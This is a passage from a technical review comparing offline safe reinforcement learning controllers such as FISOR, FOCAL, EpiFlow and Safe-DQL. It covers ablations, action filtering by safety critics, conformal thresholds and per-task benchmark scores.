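| Ant | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
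| Swimmer | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| CarButton1 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CarPush1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The average return is 0.32 for EpiFlow, 0.26 for FISOR-FM and 0.23 for FISOR. By this measure, about two thirds of EpiFlow's advantage over FISOR comes from the value function and a third from the policy. The average costs, in the same order, are 0.03, 0.11 and 0.23, so the policy accounts for more of the improvement in cost than the value function does, though mostly because of the boat.

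HalfCheetah and Ant give the clearest evidence for the value function. All three methods had zero cost on these tasks, but EpiFlow's return was 0.09 higher than FISOR-FM's on each, about three times the variation between training runs. A better ranking of safe actions should produce this pattern. The gaps on Walker2D, Swimmer and CarGoal1 are too small to support a conclusion about return.

Tayal and colleagues also varied α, the strength of the distillation term, from 0.01 to 10 on HalfCheetah to check whether it explains the result. EpiFlow's return stayed between 0.92 and 0.94, and FISOR-FM's between 0.80 and 0.87. For both methods, the cost rose from zero to between 0.04 and 0.06 when α was 1 or more. This rise is plausible because a larger α keeps the actor closer to logged data that includes unsafe behavior.

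The test has two weaknesses. Tayal and colleagues do not describe how FISOR-FM's actor uses reward, and a safety value alone would not train it to increase reward, so part of the gap may come from a different actor loss. FISOR's returns in the table are also lower than those Zheng and colleagues reported on all six tasks that both groups tested. On Ant, for example, the return is 0.65 in the new run, compared with 0.89 in the original. The settings listed for the new run include a feasibility network whose output lies between 0 and 1, but FISOR's safety critic must output negative values for safe states. This may only be a mistake in the description, but if FISOR-FM uses the same network, it is a weak baseline.

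Excluding logged actions with a positive Q_h when estimating V_r would be a simpler way to solve the fork example. The state in front of the hazard would then have a value of 0, and turning right would be the preferred action. This alternative depends on a sharp threshold, so one unsafe action that the safety critic misclassifies as safe could bring the reward of 10 back into the estimate. Without a test of this alternative, the results support learning reward and safety jointly, but they do not show that the joint value needs a reward target.

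### Regularizer, expectile and type of policy

The remaining ablations mainly use the boat task, whose data comes from random steering. Tayal and colleagues tried λ at 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At 0.1, the network still responded weakly to z and assigned high targets to places from which the boat could not earn that much reward. As λ rose, z* fell and more states counted as infeasible. They chose 0.25.

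The losses as printed help explain why the penalty acts gradually. If a state has a single logged action, the best fit at λ = 0.25 and τ = 0.9 is at most 0.14 above the training target, no matter how far that target is below the bound. Larger corrections have to build up over many steps of the recursion.

Tayal and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, tuned by checking how much V̂ varies with z and how the controller trades reward against safety. The first check can be done with the logged data alone, but the second requires a simulator or trials on the real system, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

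The expectile setting had a large effect on safety:

| τ | Episode reward | Safety rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −485.9 | 88.9% | 1.95 |
| 0.7 | −492.4 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | −496.0 | 99.9% | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | −496.1 | 100.0% | 0.00 |

Reward differs by less than 0.01 in normalized return between the top and bottom rows, so the added safety barely affected reward. A larger τ made the controller safer here but more aggressive in FISOR. At τ = 0.5, V̂ reflects the average logged action, which is poor when steering is random. Tayal and colleagues call such a value function overly conservative, yet it produced the least safe controller. They explain that it gives too little weight to safety-critical regions that are rare in the log. They also warn against values of τ very close to 1, because the fit could then depend on a few lucky transitions.

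The EpiFlow experiments also compared different policies using the same value function. A version based on Diffusion Q-learning, which trains a diffusion policy with critic gradients, had no violations either, but its episode reward was lower than with flow matching (−584.5 against −496.2). The normalized rewards were 0.77 and 0.82, both above FISOR's 0.73. Weighted behavior cloning did much worse, with a reward of −716.6 and an average cost of 18.56.

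Tayal and colleagues attribute the last result to the limited range of action distributions this policy can represent. FISOR also uses weighted behavior cloning, but with a diffusion model, and its cost on the boat was far lower. The logged data may also matter. When all the steering is random, imitation has few good examples to copy, while a critic's gradient can move the actor beyond them. Training a weighted diffusion policy on EpiFlow's value function would help separate these explanations.

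### Noise, randomness and verification

Tayal and colleagues added random noise to every action in the boat, HalfCheetah and Ant tests, at 5%, 10% and 20% of the largest allowed action. Cost rose only slightly at small and moderate noise levels, while reward fell more noticeably as the noise grew. The controllers had not trained with such noise, yet they tolerated some imprecision in how a machine carries out their commands. The test does not cover gusts of wind or other disturbances that push in the worst possible direction.

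EpiFlow's theory assumes deterministic transitions. If transitions are random, the recursion must use the worst possible next state to enforce a hard constraint. Tayal and colleagues point out that this state cannot be identified from a log that records only one outcome for each transition. Squared error averages over outcomes, so EpiFlow, like FISOR, can accept an action that is usually but not always safe.

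The EpiFlow paper also states that the method has no formal verification. Its networks only approximate V̂, so its low number of violations in tests does not guarantee safety. The paper lists two possible remedies. One is *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to set a safety margin with a known error rate. The other is to use checks based on how fast the network's output can change between neighboring states.

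## Rejecting infeasible actions at run time

FISOR and FOCAL both draw 16 candidate actions at every step and use the critics to choose which one to execute. FISOR takes the candidate with the lowest Q_h. FOCAL discards every candidate with a positive Q_h and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among the rest, or the one with the lowest Q_h if none remain. FISOR's rule gives up more reward, but FOCAL's is more sensitive to small critic errors.

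### Both rules on the same candidates

In the earlier example of a vehicle in a feasible state, the four actions were, from most to least rewarding, accelerating, coasting, braking gently and braking hard. Suppose the 16 draws include all four.

| Situation | Estimated Q_h, in the same order | FISOR executes | FOCAL executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic | 0.3, −0.1, −0.6, −0.9 | Brake hard | Coast |
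| Accelerating underestimated by 0.4 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.6, −0.9 | Brake hard | Accelerate |
| Accelerating underestimated by 1.3 | −1.0, −0.1, −0.6, −0.9 | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| Infeasible state, accurate critic | 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | Brake hard | Brake hard |

An error of just over 0.3 is enough to make FOCAL accelerate into danger, but FISOR does so only if the error exceeds 1.2.

This protection lowers FISOR's reward. Under its training weights, the policy samples hard braking only 13% of the time and coasting 56%. However, at least one of 16 draws is hard braking 88% of the time, and the rule then executes it. The vehicle coasts only if all 16 draws are coasting, which happens about once in 10,000 steps. Near a hazard, the selection step therefore overrides most of the preference for reward that the weights put into the policy. Far from any hazard, every action has a true Q_h of about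 −1, so small critic errors determine which action is selected. If those errors are unrelated to reward, the selection amounts to a random draw from the policy, and the weights still have their effect.

With four candidates instead of 16, hard braking would be chosen 42% of the time. This is consistent with the only test of the number of candidates that Zheng and colleagues report, which used the easier pushing task. FISOR became more conservative as the number of candidates increased, with little effect on whether it met the safety criterion. They present the results as curves and chose 16 candidates for all tasks.

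### The chance of drawing a safe action

If a share p of the policy's samples is safe in some state, the chance that N draws contain at least one safe action is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

If each candidate has a 10% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one of 16 is safe is about 81%. If each has a 30% chance, this rises to 99.7%, but over 100 such steps there is still a 28% chance that all 16 candidates are unsafe at least once.

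The formula assumes independent draws, which holds within a single state because each candidate starts from fresh random numbers. But p can differ greatly between states. If p is 20% in half the states and zero in the other half, the average is still 10%, but the chance of finding a safe candidate falls from 81% to 49%, and more draws cannot help in the states where the policy never produces a safe action.

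Keswani and colleagues note that if the policy gives safe actions some probability, the chance that N sampled actions include a safe one approaches 1 as N grows, and an exact critic would then identify the safe actions. They write that with a learned critic and a finite N, filtering reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

### When an unsafe action passes

Suppose 8 of the 16 candidates are unsafe and the critic wrongly passes each with a probability of 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. More draws raise this chance along with the chance of finding a safe action:

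| Candidates | Safe action present if 10% are safe | Safe action present if 30% are safe | Unsafe action passes if half are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 10% |
| 16 | 81% | 99.7% | 34% |
| 64 | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 81% |

How often the controller executes such an action depends on its selection rule. If unsafe actions bring more reward, as driving straight through a hazard often does, FOCAL executes one whenever one passes, so its failure rate is 34%. FISOR's rate depends on the size of the error. If the misjudged actions get values just below zero and the safe ones are clearly negative, FISOR never chooses a misjudged action. If their estimates are indistinguishable from those of the safe actions, it chooses one about 4% of the time. Its rate reaches 34% only if the misjudged actions get lower values than every safe candidate. This is most likely for unfamiliar actions, where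 the critic has to extrapolate.

Both rules choose the highest or lowest of several noisy estimates, which favors candidates with large errors. If 16 actions are equally safe and the critic's independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest estimate is on average about 0.35 too low. With 64 candidates, it is about 0.47 too low. Likewise, the highest reward estimate, which FOCAL selects, tends to be too high. A critic that is right on average can therefore be systematically too optimistic about the action the controller executes.

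Critic errors are unlikely to be independent, because one network scores all the candidates and similar actions tend to get similar errors. If all eight unsafe candidates shared the same error, the chance that any passed would fall from 34% to 5%, but whenever one passed, all eight would. The error could also persist over several steps, since the state changes little from one step to the next.

Both methods use the larger of two Q_h estimates, which helps only to the extent that the two critics make different errors. If their errors were fully independent, the 5% per action would drop to 0.25% and the 34% to 2%. But both critics learn from the same log, so they are likely to share many errors.

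### FOCAL's tests of filtering

Keswani and colleagues varied the number of candidates on five tasks. The table gives FOCAL's normalized return for each number of candidates, and the last column lists the four normalized costs in the same order.

| Task | Return, 1 candidate | Return, 4 candidates | Return, 16 candidates | Return, 64 candidates | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.42, 0.31 |
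| Hopper | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.40, 0.23, 0, 0 |
| AntRun | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 | All zero |
| BallCircle | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | All zero |
| BallRun | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | All zero |

Filtering helped most on Hopper, where it removed the remaining violations and raised the return by two thirds. But FOCAL met the cost limit on all five tasks with a single candidate, so it didn't need filtering to count as safe on these tasks. None of the five involves obstacles or traffic, where filtering might matter more.

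The return fell on every task when the number of candidates rose from 16 to 64. Most of the drops are small, and Keswani and colleagues chose 16 from these same results, which biases the comparison toward that setting. Still, overestimated rewards would produce this pattern. For Walker2d, they suggest instead that a larger set favors actions with a lower estimated hazard, which reduces the return. FOCAL's rule ranks candidates by hazard only when none passes, so this explanation can apply only in those states.

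They also measured the safety critic's errors on the actions FOCAL executed. They counted a step as unsafe if any violation followed later in the episode. On two running tasks no violations occurred. The other three gave these results:

| Task | Unsafe steps the critic passed | Safe steps the critic rejected | Passed steps followed by a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.6% |
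| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 3.0% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 10.3% |

The first column probably overstates how often the critic passes a typical unsafe candidate. A sound action counts as unsafe if FOCAL later makes a mistake, and FOCAL's rule is more likely to execute unsafe actions that the critic has misjudged. The benchmark comparison in the same paper lists zero cost for CarCircle, so these measurements apparently come from different runs.

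FOCAL executes an action with a positive Q_h only as a fallback, when all 16 candidates fail the test. The three columns together imply that it did so on about 38% of steps on DroneRun, 33% on CarCircle and 43% on AntCircle. On these steps, FOCAL follows the same lowest-Q_h rule as FISOR. Many of them were safe, so either the critic was too strict or the policy produced too few safe candidates.

### Calibrating the threshold

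A stricter threshold, such as Q_h ≤ −0.3 instead of Q_h ≤ 0, would reject more of the unsafe actions whose Q_h values the critic underestimates. The March preprint of Safe Flow Q-Learning uses conformal prediction to set its safety threshold. Tayal and colleagues add this step to account for errors in a safety boundary learned from limited data, and they describe the resulting guarantee as probabilistic.

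A standard version of the technique sorts, say, 99 held-out unsafe actions by estimated Q_h. If the fifth-lowest estimate is −0.3, the rule accepts only actions with estimates below −0.3. A new unsafe action from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Its estimate falls below −0.3 only if it takes one of the five lowest places, so the rule accepts it at most 5% of the time. This holds however inaccurate the critic is, although a poor critic forces a strict threshold that also rejects many safe actions.

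The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new example and the held-out ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. A finished controller breaks this condition when it visits states that are rare in the log or chooses actions by their estimates. With eight unsafe candidates and a 5% error rate per action, the chance of accepting at least one can be up to 40%, or 34% if the errors are independent. Limiting that chance to 5% without assuming independence would require an error rate of 0.625% per action and at least 159 unsafe examples. Safe Flow Q-Learning executes only one action, but it can also exploit critic errors because its training pushes that action toward high reward wherever the critic allows it.

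The held-out examples also need correct labels. An action is unsafe in the sense of Q_h if no later behavior could prevent a violation, but a log records only what happened under the controllers that produced it, so a logged crash might have been avoidable. Even with perfect labels, a 5% error rate per action would not satisfy a hard constraint, because the risk accumulates over an episode.

### Correcting an action instead of rejecting it

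If engineers can specify the allowed actions in advance, a controller can move a forbidden action into the allowed set instead of relying on one of its samples being allowed. One way is *projection*, which replaces the action with the nearest allowed one. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed a related correction for robot arms with flow-matching policies. The limits apply to the position of each of 12 arm joints and, in some tests, to how far a joint may move in one step.

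They first checked whether training on safe data would make a correction unnecessary. For each task, they set the limits from the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations, so every demonstration satisfied them. They then trained two existing robot models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on the demonstrations and tested them in familiar conditions. Averaged over four tasks, π0.5 satisfied all the position limits on only 51% of steps, and Fast-WAM on 23%.

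This supports the earlier point that removing unsafe examples does not prevent unsafe actions. The figures are low partly because the limits are tight. Several limits are exactly zero, so an error of a thousandth of a radian at a joint resting at zero counts as a violation. A step also passes only if all 12 joints comply. If each joint complied independently 95% of the time, only 54% of steps would pass.

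ActSafeGuard starts from random noise inside the allowed set and checks every step of the flow that turns the noise into an action. Let x be the current point and d the proposed step, and let each limit have the form aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. The method multiplies d by

$$s = \min\left\{1,\ \min_{i:\,a_i\cdot d>0}\frac{b_i-a_i\cdot x}{a_i\cdot d}\right\}.$$

The fraction is the share of the step that the point can take before it reaches limit i. Suppose two joints are at (0.8, 0), the first joint's limit is 1, and the proposed step is (0.4, 0.2). Only half the step fits, so the new point is (1, 0.1). Projection would instead move the endpoint of the full step, (1.2, 0.2), to (1, 0.2). Because the starting point is allowed and no step leaves the allowed set, the final action is always allowed.

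The same correction also runs during training, so the model can learn to move along a limit instead of running into it. In simulation, Ma and colleagues compared the correction with projection and with *truncation*, which clips the finished action. All three satisfied the limits at every step. Their average task success rates were as follows.

| Method | π0.5, position limits | π0.5, position and speed limits | Fast-WAM, position limits | Fast-WAM, position and speed limits |
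|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.25% | 75.25% | 83.25% | 83.25% |
| Projection | 74.75% | 76.25% | 76.25% | 75.50% |
| Truncation | 77.25% | 76.75% | 79.50% | 81.75% |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.25% | 81.50% | 82.00% | 83.00% |

To test the role of training, they kept the correction active but blocked gradients through the scaling factor s. The success rate then fell from 98% to 3% for placing a shoe under both kinds of limits, but only from 97% to 95% for placing a cup under position limits. Projection, which plays no part in training, still succeeded at placing the shoe 84% of the time, so including the correction in training while blocking some of its gradients seems to do more harm than leaving it out.

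Joint limits are much easier to enforce than feasibility because they depend only on the current position and the planned movement. A vehicle can obey every limit on acceleration and steering and still be unable to avoid a hazard. To enforce feasibility in the same way, the controller would need the set of actions with Q_h ≤ 0, but FISOR and FOCAL have only a learned estimate of it. Shortening a step until the estimated Q_h reached zero would leave the action on the estimated boundary, where any underestimate of Q_h makes it unsafe. The feasible set can also have gaps. In the steering example, where angles between −0.5 and 0.5 cause a collision, a flow that starts on the right and heads left would stop at 0.5 and never reach the safe angles on the left. Rejection can choose a candidate from either side, provided the policy samples one there and the critic correctly classifies it as safe.

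## Violations and reward on the offline safety benchmark

On the DSRL benchmark, FISOR and FOCAL each kept average cost within the limit on all of its 26 tested tasks. The cost was 0.00 on 7 of FISOR's tasks and 10 of FOCAL's. On the tasks they share, FISOR more often had the lower cost, and FOCAL more often had the higher return.

### Scores by task family

Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with TREBI and five other methods. Behavior cloning imitates all the logged data. CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer) predicts actions from a target return and a target cost. BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to an offline value-learning method, CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, and COptiDICE reweights the logged data to meet a cost limit. Keswani and colleagues used the same cost limits and number of episodes, but left out TREBI and added LSPC and FOCAL.

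Each family column gives normalized return, then normalized cost. The limits are listed in the order SafetyGymnasium, BulletSafetyGym, MetaDrive. The averages for EpiFlow and Safe-DQL, a 2026 soft-constraint method, are plain means of their task scores.

| Method | Scores from | Cost limits | Training runs × episodes | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
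| Behavior cloning | Zheng and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.35, 6.05 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 | 0 of 26 |
| CDT | Zheng and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.50, 4.31 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 | 8 of 26 |
| BCQ-Lag | Zheng and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.38, 11.38 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 | 0 of 26 |
| CPQ | Zheng and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.02, 10.58 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 | 13 of 26 |
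| COptiDICE | Zheng and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.29, 5.94 | 0.55, 7.64 | 0.63, 10.26 | 2 of 26 |
| TREBI | Zheng and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.28, 1.36 | 0.56, 2.45 | 0.13, 3.18 | 5 of 26 |
| FISOR | Zheng and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 | 26 of 26 |
| FISOR | Keswani and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 | 26 of 26 |
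| LSPC | Keswani and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 | 15 of 26 |
| FOCAL | Keswani and colleagues | 10, 5, 5 | 3 × 20 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 | 26 of 26 |
| EpiFlow | Tayal and colleagues | 10 | 5 × 500 | 0.26, 0.04 (8 tasks) | No violations observed | Not tested | 16 of 16 |
| Safe-DQL | Its developers | Not stated | 3 × 20 | 0.40, 0.19 (6 tasks) | 0.59, 0.15 (6 tasks) | Not tested | 12 of 12 |

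The second FISOR row does not independently confirm the first. On the 24 tasks that the two papers share, all 288 scores for FISOR and the five older methods agree to two decimals. Keswani and colleagues write that they used the official implementations, but they probably took the figures from the earlier paper, since new training runs would be unlikely to reproduce so many scores exactly.

FISOR's SafetyGymnasium averages differ between the two rows because they cover different tasks. Keswani and colleagues dropped the two tasks in which a car pushes an object and added speed-limit tasks for the Hopper and Walker2d robots. The change favors FOCAL, which had a return of 0.83 and no cost on Hopper, compared with a return of 0.14 and a cost of 0.55 for FISOR. On the seven shared SafetyGymnasium tasks, FOCAL's average return is 0.39 and FISOR's is 0.33, with average costs of 0.44 and 0.29. The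 equal costs of 0.39 in the table therefore do not show that FOCAL's cost is about 50% higher on the shared tasks.

On the driving tasks, FOCAL and FISOR earned the same reward, but FOCAL's cost was nearly three times FISOR's. The nine returns printed for FOCAL average 0.36, slightly more than the 0.35 in its summary row.

LSPC exceeded the limit on 11 tasks: six driving tasks, the four car navigation tasks and CarRun. It ran with its published settings, and a narrower range of codes might have lowered both its cost and its reward. CPQ met the limit on 13 tasks but never returned more than 0.08 on them.

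The pass mark also favors methods that aim for zero cost. A soft-constraint method aims for the cost limit itself, so a small error can take it over, while FISOR aims for zero and can err by the full limit and still pass. TREBI met the limit on only five tasks, but it exceeded the limit by less than a third on seven others.

### Scores that don't fit the same scale

EpiFlow's reported average return is lower than FISOR's, but the two averages come from different tasks and starting states. When Tayal and colleagues ran FISOR on the same eight SafetyGymnasium tasks as EpiFlow, it averaged a return of 0.16 and a cost of 0.15, while EpiFlow averaged 0.26 and 0.04. They also report that EpiFlow earned the highest return among the methods with no observed violations on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. Every test episode started in a safe state, so these scores do not measure recovery from an unsafe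 start.

Safe Flow Q-Learning had no collisions in 500 boat runs, but those runs are not part of DSRL. SDGD's scores depend on the cost limit chosen for each run. FAWAC's scores are based on limits of up to 40, which are looser than FISOR's.

### Safe-DQL

Safe Diffusion Q-learning, or Safe-DQL, trains a diffusion policy with critic gradients and adds a penalty for expected cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, minimize

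$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,\hat a)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ Q_c(s,\hat a)-\kappa\}\big],$$

where L_BC is the diffusion model's imitation loss, â is an action from the policy, and κ is the allowed cost. Q_c is the larger of two cost estimates and Q_r the smaller of two reward estimates. The penalty is zero while the predicted cost is at most κ, so it doesn't push the policy toward unnecessary caution. Above κ, the reward and cost gradients act together, and λ must be large enough for the cost gradient to win.

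Their safety theorem bounds the expected discounted cost of the trained policy by

$$\kappa + \epsilon_c + \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\pi_0) + 2\eta B_r}{\lambda} + 2B_c\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu_0, D_S).$$

Here ε_c is the error of the cost critic, π₀ is a policy known to be safe, and B_r and B_c are the largest possible discounted reward and cost. The last term compares the distribution of starting states, μ₀, with that of all logged states, D_S. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

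Raising λ shrinks the third term but not the last one. Suppose episodes last 200 steps, no state resembles a starting state after the first step, and the cost per step is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, B_c is 100 and TV is 0.995, so the last term is 199. The discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The bound is informative only when the logged states are distributed much like the starting states.

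Safe-DQL stayed within the stated threshold on all 12 tasks and had a cost of 0.00 on three of them. Kushwaha and colleagues do not give the cost limit in units per episode. Their scores for the older methods on CarCircle, CarRun and BallRun match those Zheng and colleagues printed for a limit of 5. The scores on the other shared tasks differ, so the limit may vary between tasks.

If the limit for those three tasks was 5, the results compare as follows.

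| Task | Safe-DQL: return, cost | FISOR: return, cost | FOCAL: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.11 | 0.71, 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.73, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.14 | 0.83, 0.00 |
| BallRun | 0.25, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.00 | 0.28, 0.00 |

A direct cost penalty can therefore perform nearly as well as a feasibility-based method on easy tasks. The Safe-DQL tests leave out the driving tasks and the car's button-pressing tasks, where soft-constraint methods usually fail.

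### How close the costs are to zero

A policy can stay within the cost limit and still violate the constraint frequently. FISOR's normalized cost of 0.89 on CarPush2 is about 8.9 units of cost per episode, or roughly nine unsafe steps if each adds a cost of 1.

The methods differ more clearly under stricter limits than under the official one. The table shows how many of the 24 shared tasks each method would pass.

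| Normalized cost | FISOR | FOCAL | LSPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 24 | 24 | 13 |
| At most 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| At most 0.1 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.00 | 7 | 9 | 4 |

If the limits were halved, FISOR would exceed them on four more tasks and FOCAL on 14 more. FOCAL tends either to avoid violations completely or to come fairly close to the limit. On five of the nine driving tasks, its cost is between 0.79 and 0.94, although its training includes no cost limit that would keep it there. With another set of training runs, FOCAL could easily exceed the limit on some of these tasks.

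The variation between runs supports this. If three runs have mean m and standard deviation s, the highest of them is at least m + s/√3. When that sum exceeds 1, at least one controller must have broken the limit, even if the average is within it. By this test, FOCAL had an unsafe run on CarButton2, CarGoal2, and the hard roads with sparse and medium traffic. FISOR had one on CarGoal1 and Walker2d. FOCAL's score on CarGoal2, 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, requires one controller to have averaged about 19 units of cost per episode and the other two almost none.

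### What a clean test can establish

A score of 0.00 does not rule out violations. With a limit of 10, a total cost of 2 over 60 episodes gives a normalized cost of 0.003, which rounds to 0.00.

Even if all 60 episodes were clean, the test would rule out only violation rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, because a controller that violates the limit in 5% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 60 in a row without a violation. EpiFlow's 2,500 episodes per task would lower that bound to 0.12% if they were independent, but all five training runs start from the same 500 states, and 500 independent episodes give a bound of 0.6%. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one episode in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean episodes.

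These bounds apply to the controllers tested and are much weaker evidence about the next controller the same method would train. If three training runs all produce safe controllers, the method could still produce an unsafe one up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. With five safe runs, the upper bound is 45%.

On CarCircle, for example, FOCAL's benchmark cost is 0.00, but the error rates that Keswani and colleagues measured for its safety critic imply that, for about 16% of steps, a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode. If the episodes were equally long, at least 16% of them contained a violation. A controller with that rate would complete 60 episodes in a row without a violation less than once in 10,000 attempts. The benchmark score therefore can't apply to the controllers in both tests.

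### The reward given up, task by task

The next table gives return and cost for each task. The last column shows which of the six older methods had the highest return within the cost limit. TREBI has no scores for Hopper and Walker2d. The driving tasks are labeled by road difficulty and traffic.

| Task | FISOR | FOCAL | LSPC | Best older method within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | −0.02, 0.26 | −0.01, 0.72 | −0.04, 3.36 | None |
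| CarButton2 | 0.01, 0.58 | 0.00, 0.91 | −0.11, 2.09 | TREBI: −0.03, 0.97 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28, 0.28 | Not tested | Not tested | CPQ: 0.08, 0.77 |
| CarPush2 | 0.14, 0.89 | Not tested | Not tested | None |
| CarGoal1 | 0.49, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.28, 1.17 | None |
| CarGoal2 | 0.06, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.65 | 0.17, 2.16 | None |
| AntVelocity | 0.89, 0.00 | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.69 | CDT: 0.98, 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.89, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.31 | CDT: 0.97, 0.55 |
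| Swimmer | −0.04, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 0.62, 0.62 | None |
| Hopper | 0.14, 0.55 | 0.83, 0.00 | 0.73, 0.45 | CDT: 0.64, 0.72 |
| Walker2d | 0.57, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.42 | 0.80, 0.76 | BCQ-Lag: 0.80, 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.45, 0.03 | 0.34, 0.00 | 0.15, 0.00 | CPQ: 0.00, 0.00 |
| BallRun | 0.18, 0.00 | 0.28, 0.00 | 0.16, 0.00 | CDT: 0.32, 0.45 |
| CarRun | 0.73, 0.14 | 0.83, 0.00 | 0.97, 2.06 | COptiDICE: 0.92, 0.00 |
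| DroneRun | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.56, 0.29 | CDT: 0.58, 0.30 |
| AntCircle | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.52, 0.76 | 0.24, 0.17 | CPQ: 0.00, 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.34, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.00 | None |
| CarCircle | 0.40, 0.11 | 0.71, 0.00 | 0.62, 0.05 | TREBI: 0.49, 0.73 |
| DroneCircle | 0.48, 0.00 | 0.54, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.00 | None |
| Easy, sparse | 0.38, 0.53 | 0.26, 0.31 | 0.50, 1.57 | CDT: 0.05, 0.10 |
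| Easy, medium | 0.38, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.51 | 0.58, 1.45 | CDT: 0.27, 0.24 |
| Easy, dense | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.54 | 0.57, 1.81 | CPQ: −0.06, 0.29 |
| Medium, sparse | 0.42, 0.22 | 0.64, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.91 | CPQ: −0.08, 0.18 |
| Medium, medium | 0.39, 0.08 | 0.65, 0.94 | 0.90, 1.21 | CPQ: −0.08, 0.28 |
| Medium, dense | 0.49, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.68 | CDT: 0.29, 0.77 |
| Hard, sparse | 0.30, 0.01 | 0.24, 0.89 | 0.19, 1.20 | CDT: 0.17, 0.47 |
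| Hard, medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.20, 0.86 | 0.33, 0.84 | CPQ: −0.05, 0.24 |
| Hard, dense | 0.30, 0.34 | 0.30, 0.59 | 0.52, 1.28 | CPQ: −0.04, 0.24 |

Zheng and colleagues write that FISOR earned the highest return among safe methods on most tasks, and it did so on 20 of 26 in their results. The competition on those 20 was weak, since no other method met the limit on seven, and the best safe competitor returned 0.08 or less on ten more. In the later comparison, which includes LSPC and FOCAL, FISOR had the highest safe return on 7 of 26 tasks, including one tie.

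On average over those 26 tasks, FISOR's return was 0.18 below the best return within the limit, and FOCAL's was 0.08 below. These gaps somewhat overstate the loss in return, because picking the best of several noisy results favors lucky ones, and some of the methods with the best returns had much higher costs.

FISOR could have earned much of the reward it lost without giving up safety. On nine tasks, another controller earned more with a recorded cost of 0.00. FOCAL did so on eight, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and CarCircle. BCQ-Lag, a soft-constraint method that broke the limit on all 26 of FISOR's original tasks, did so on Walker2d. COptiDICE also beat both FISOR and FOCAL on CarRun with no recorded cost. No method reached zero cost on the driving tasks, so the scores don't show how much reward a controller would have to give up there to avoid all violations.

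Swimmer has the largest gap in return between FISOR and LSPC of any task that both papers tested. FISOR returned −0.04, less than the worst logged run, while LSPC returned 0.62 and stayed within the limit on average. LSPC's average cost was also 0.62, but with a standard deviation of 1.07, so one of its three controllers broke the limit and produced nearly all the cost, about 18.6 units per episode. The standard deviation of the returns was only 0.21, so all three must have returned at least 0.35, which shows that a controller can swim much faster than FISOR's with almost no violations.

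FOCAL earned a reward of 0.13 on Swimmer, and EpiFlow earned −0.04 in its own test. Like FISOR, both estimate the worst violation, while LSPC estimates expected cost. The safety estimate may therefore limit reward on Swimmer more than the type of policy does, but no experiment has separated the two effects.

### Other cost limits and adapted online methods

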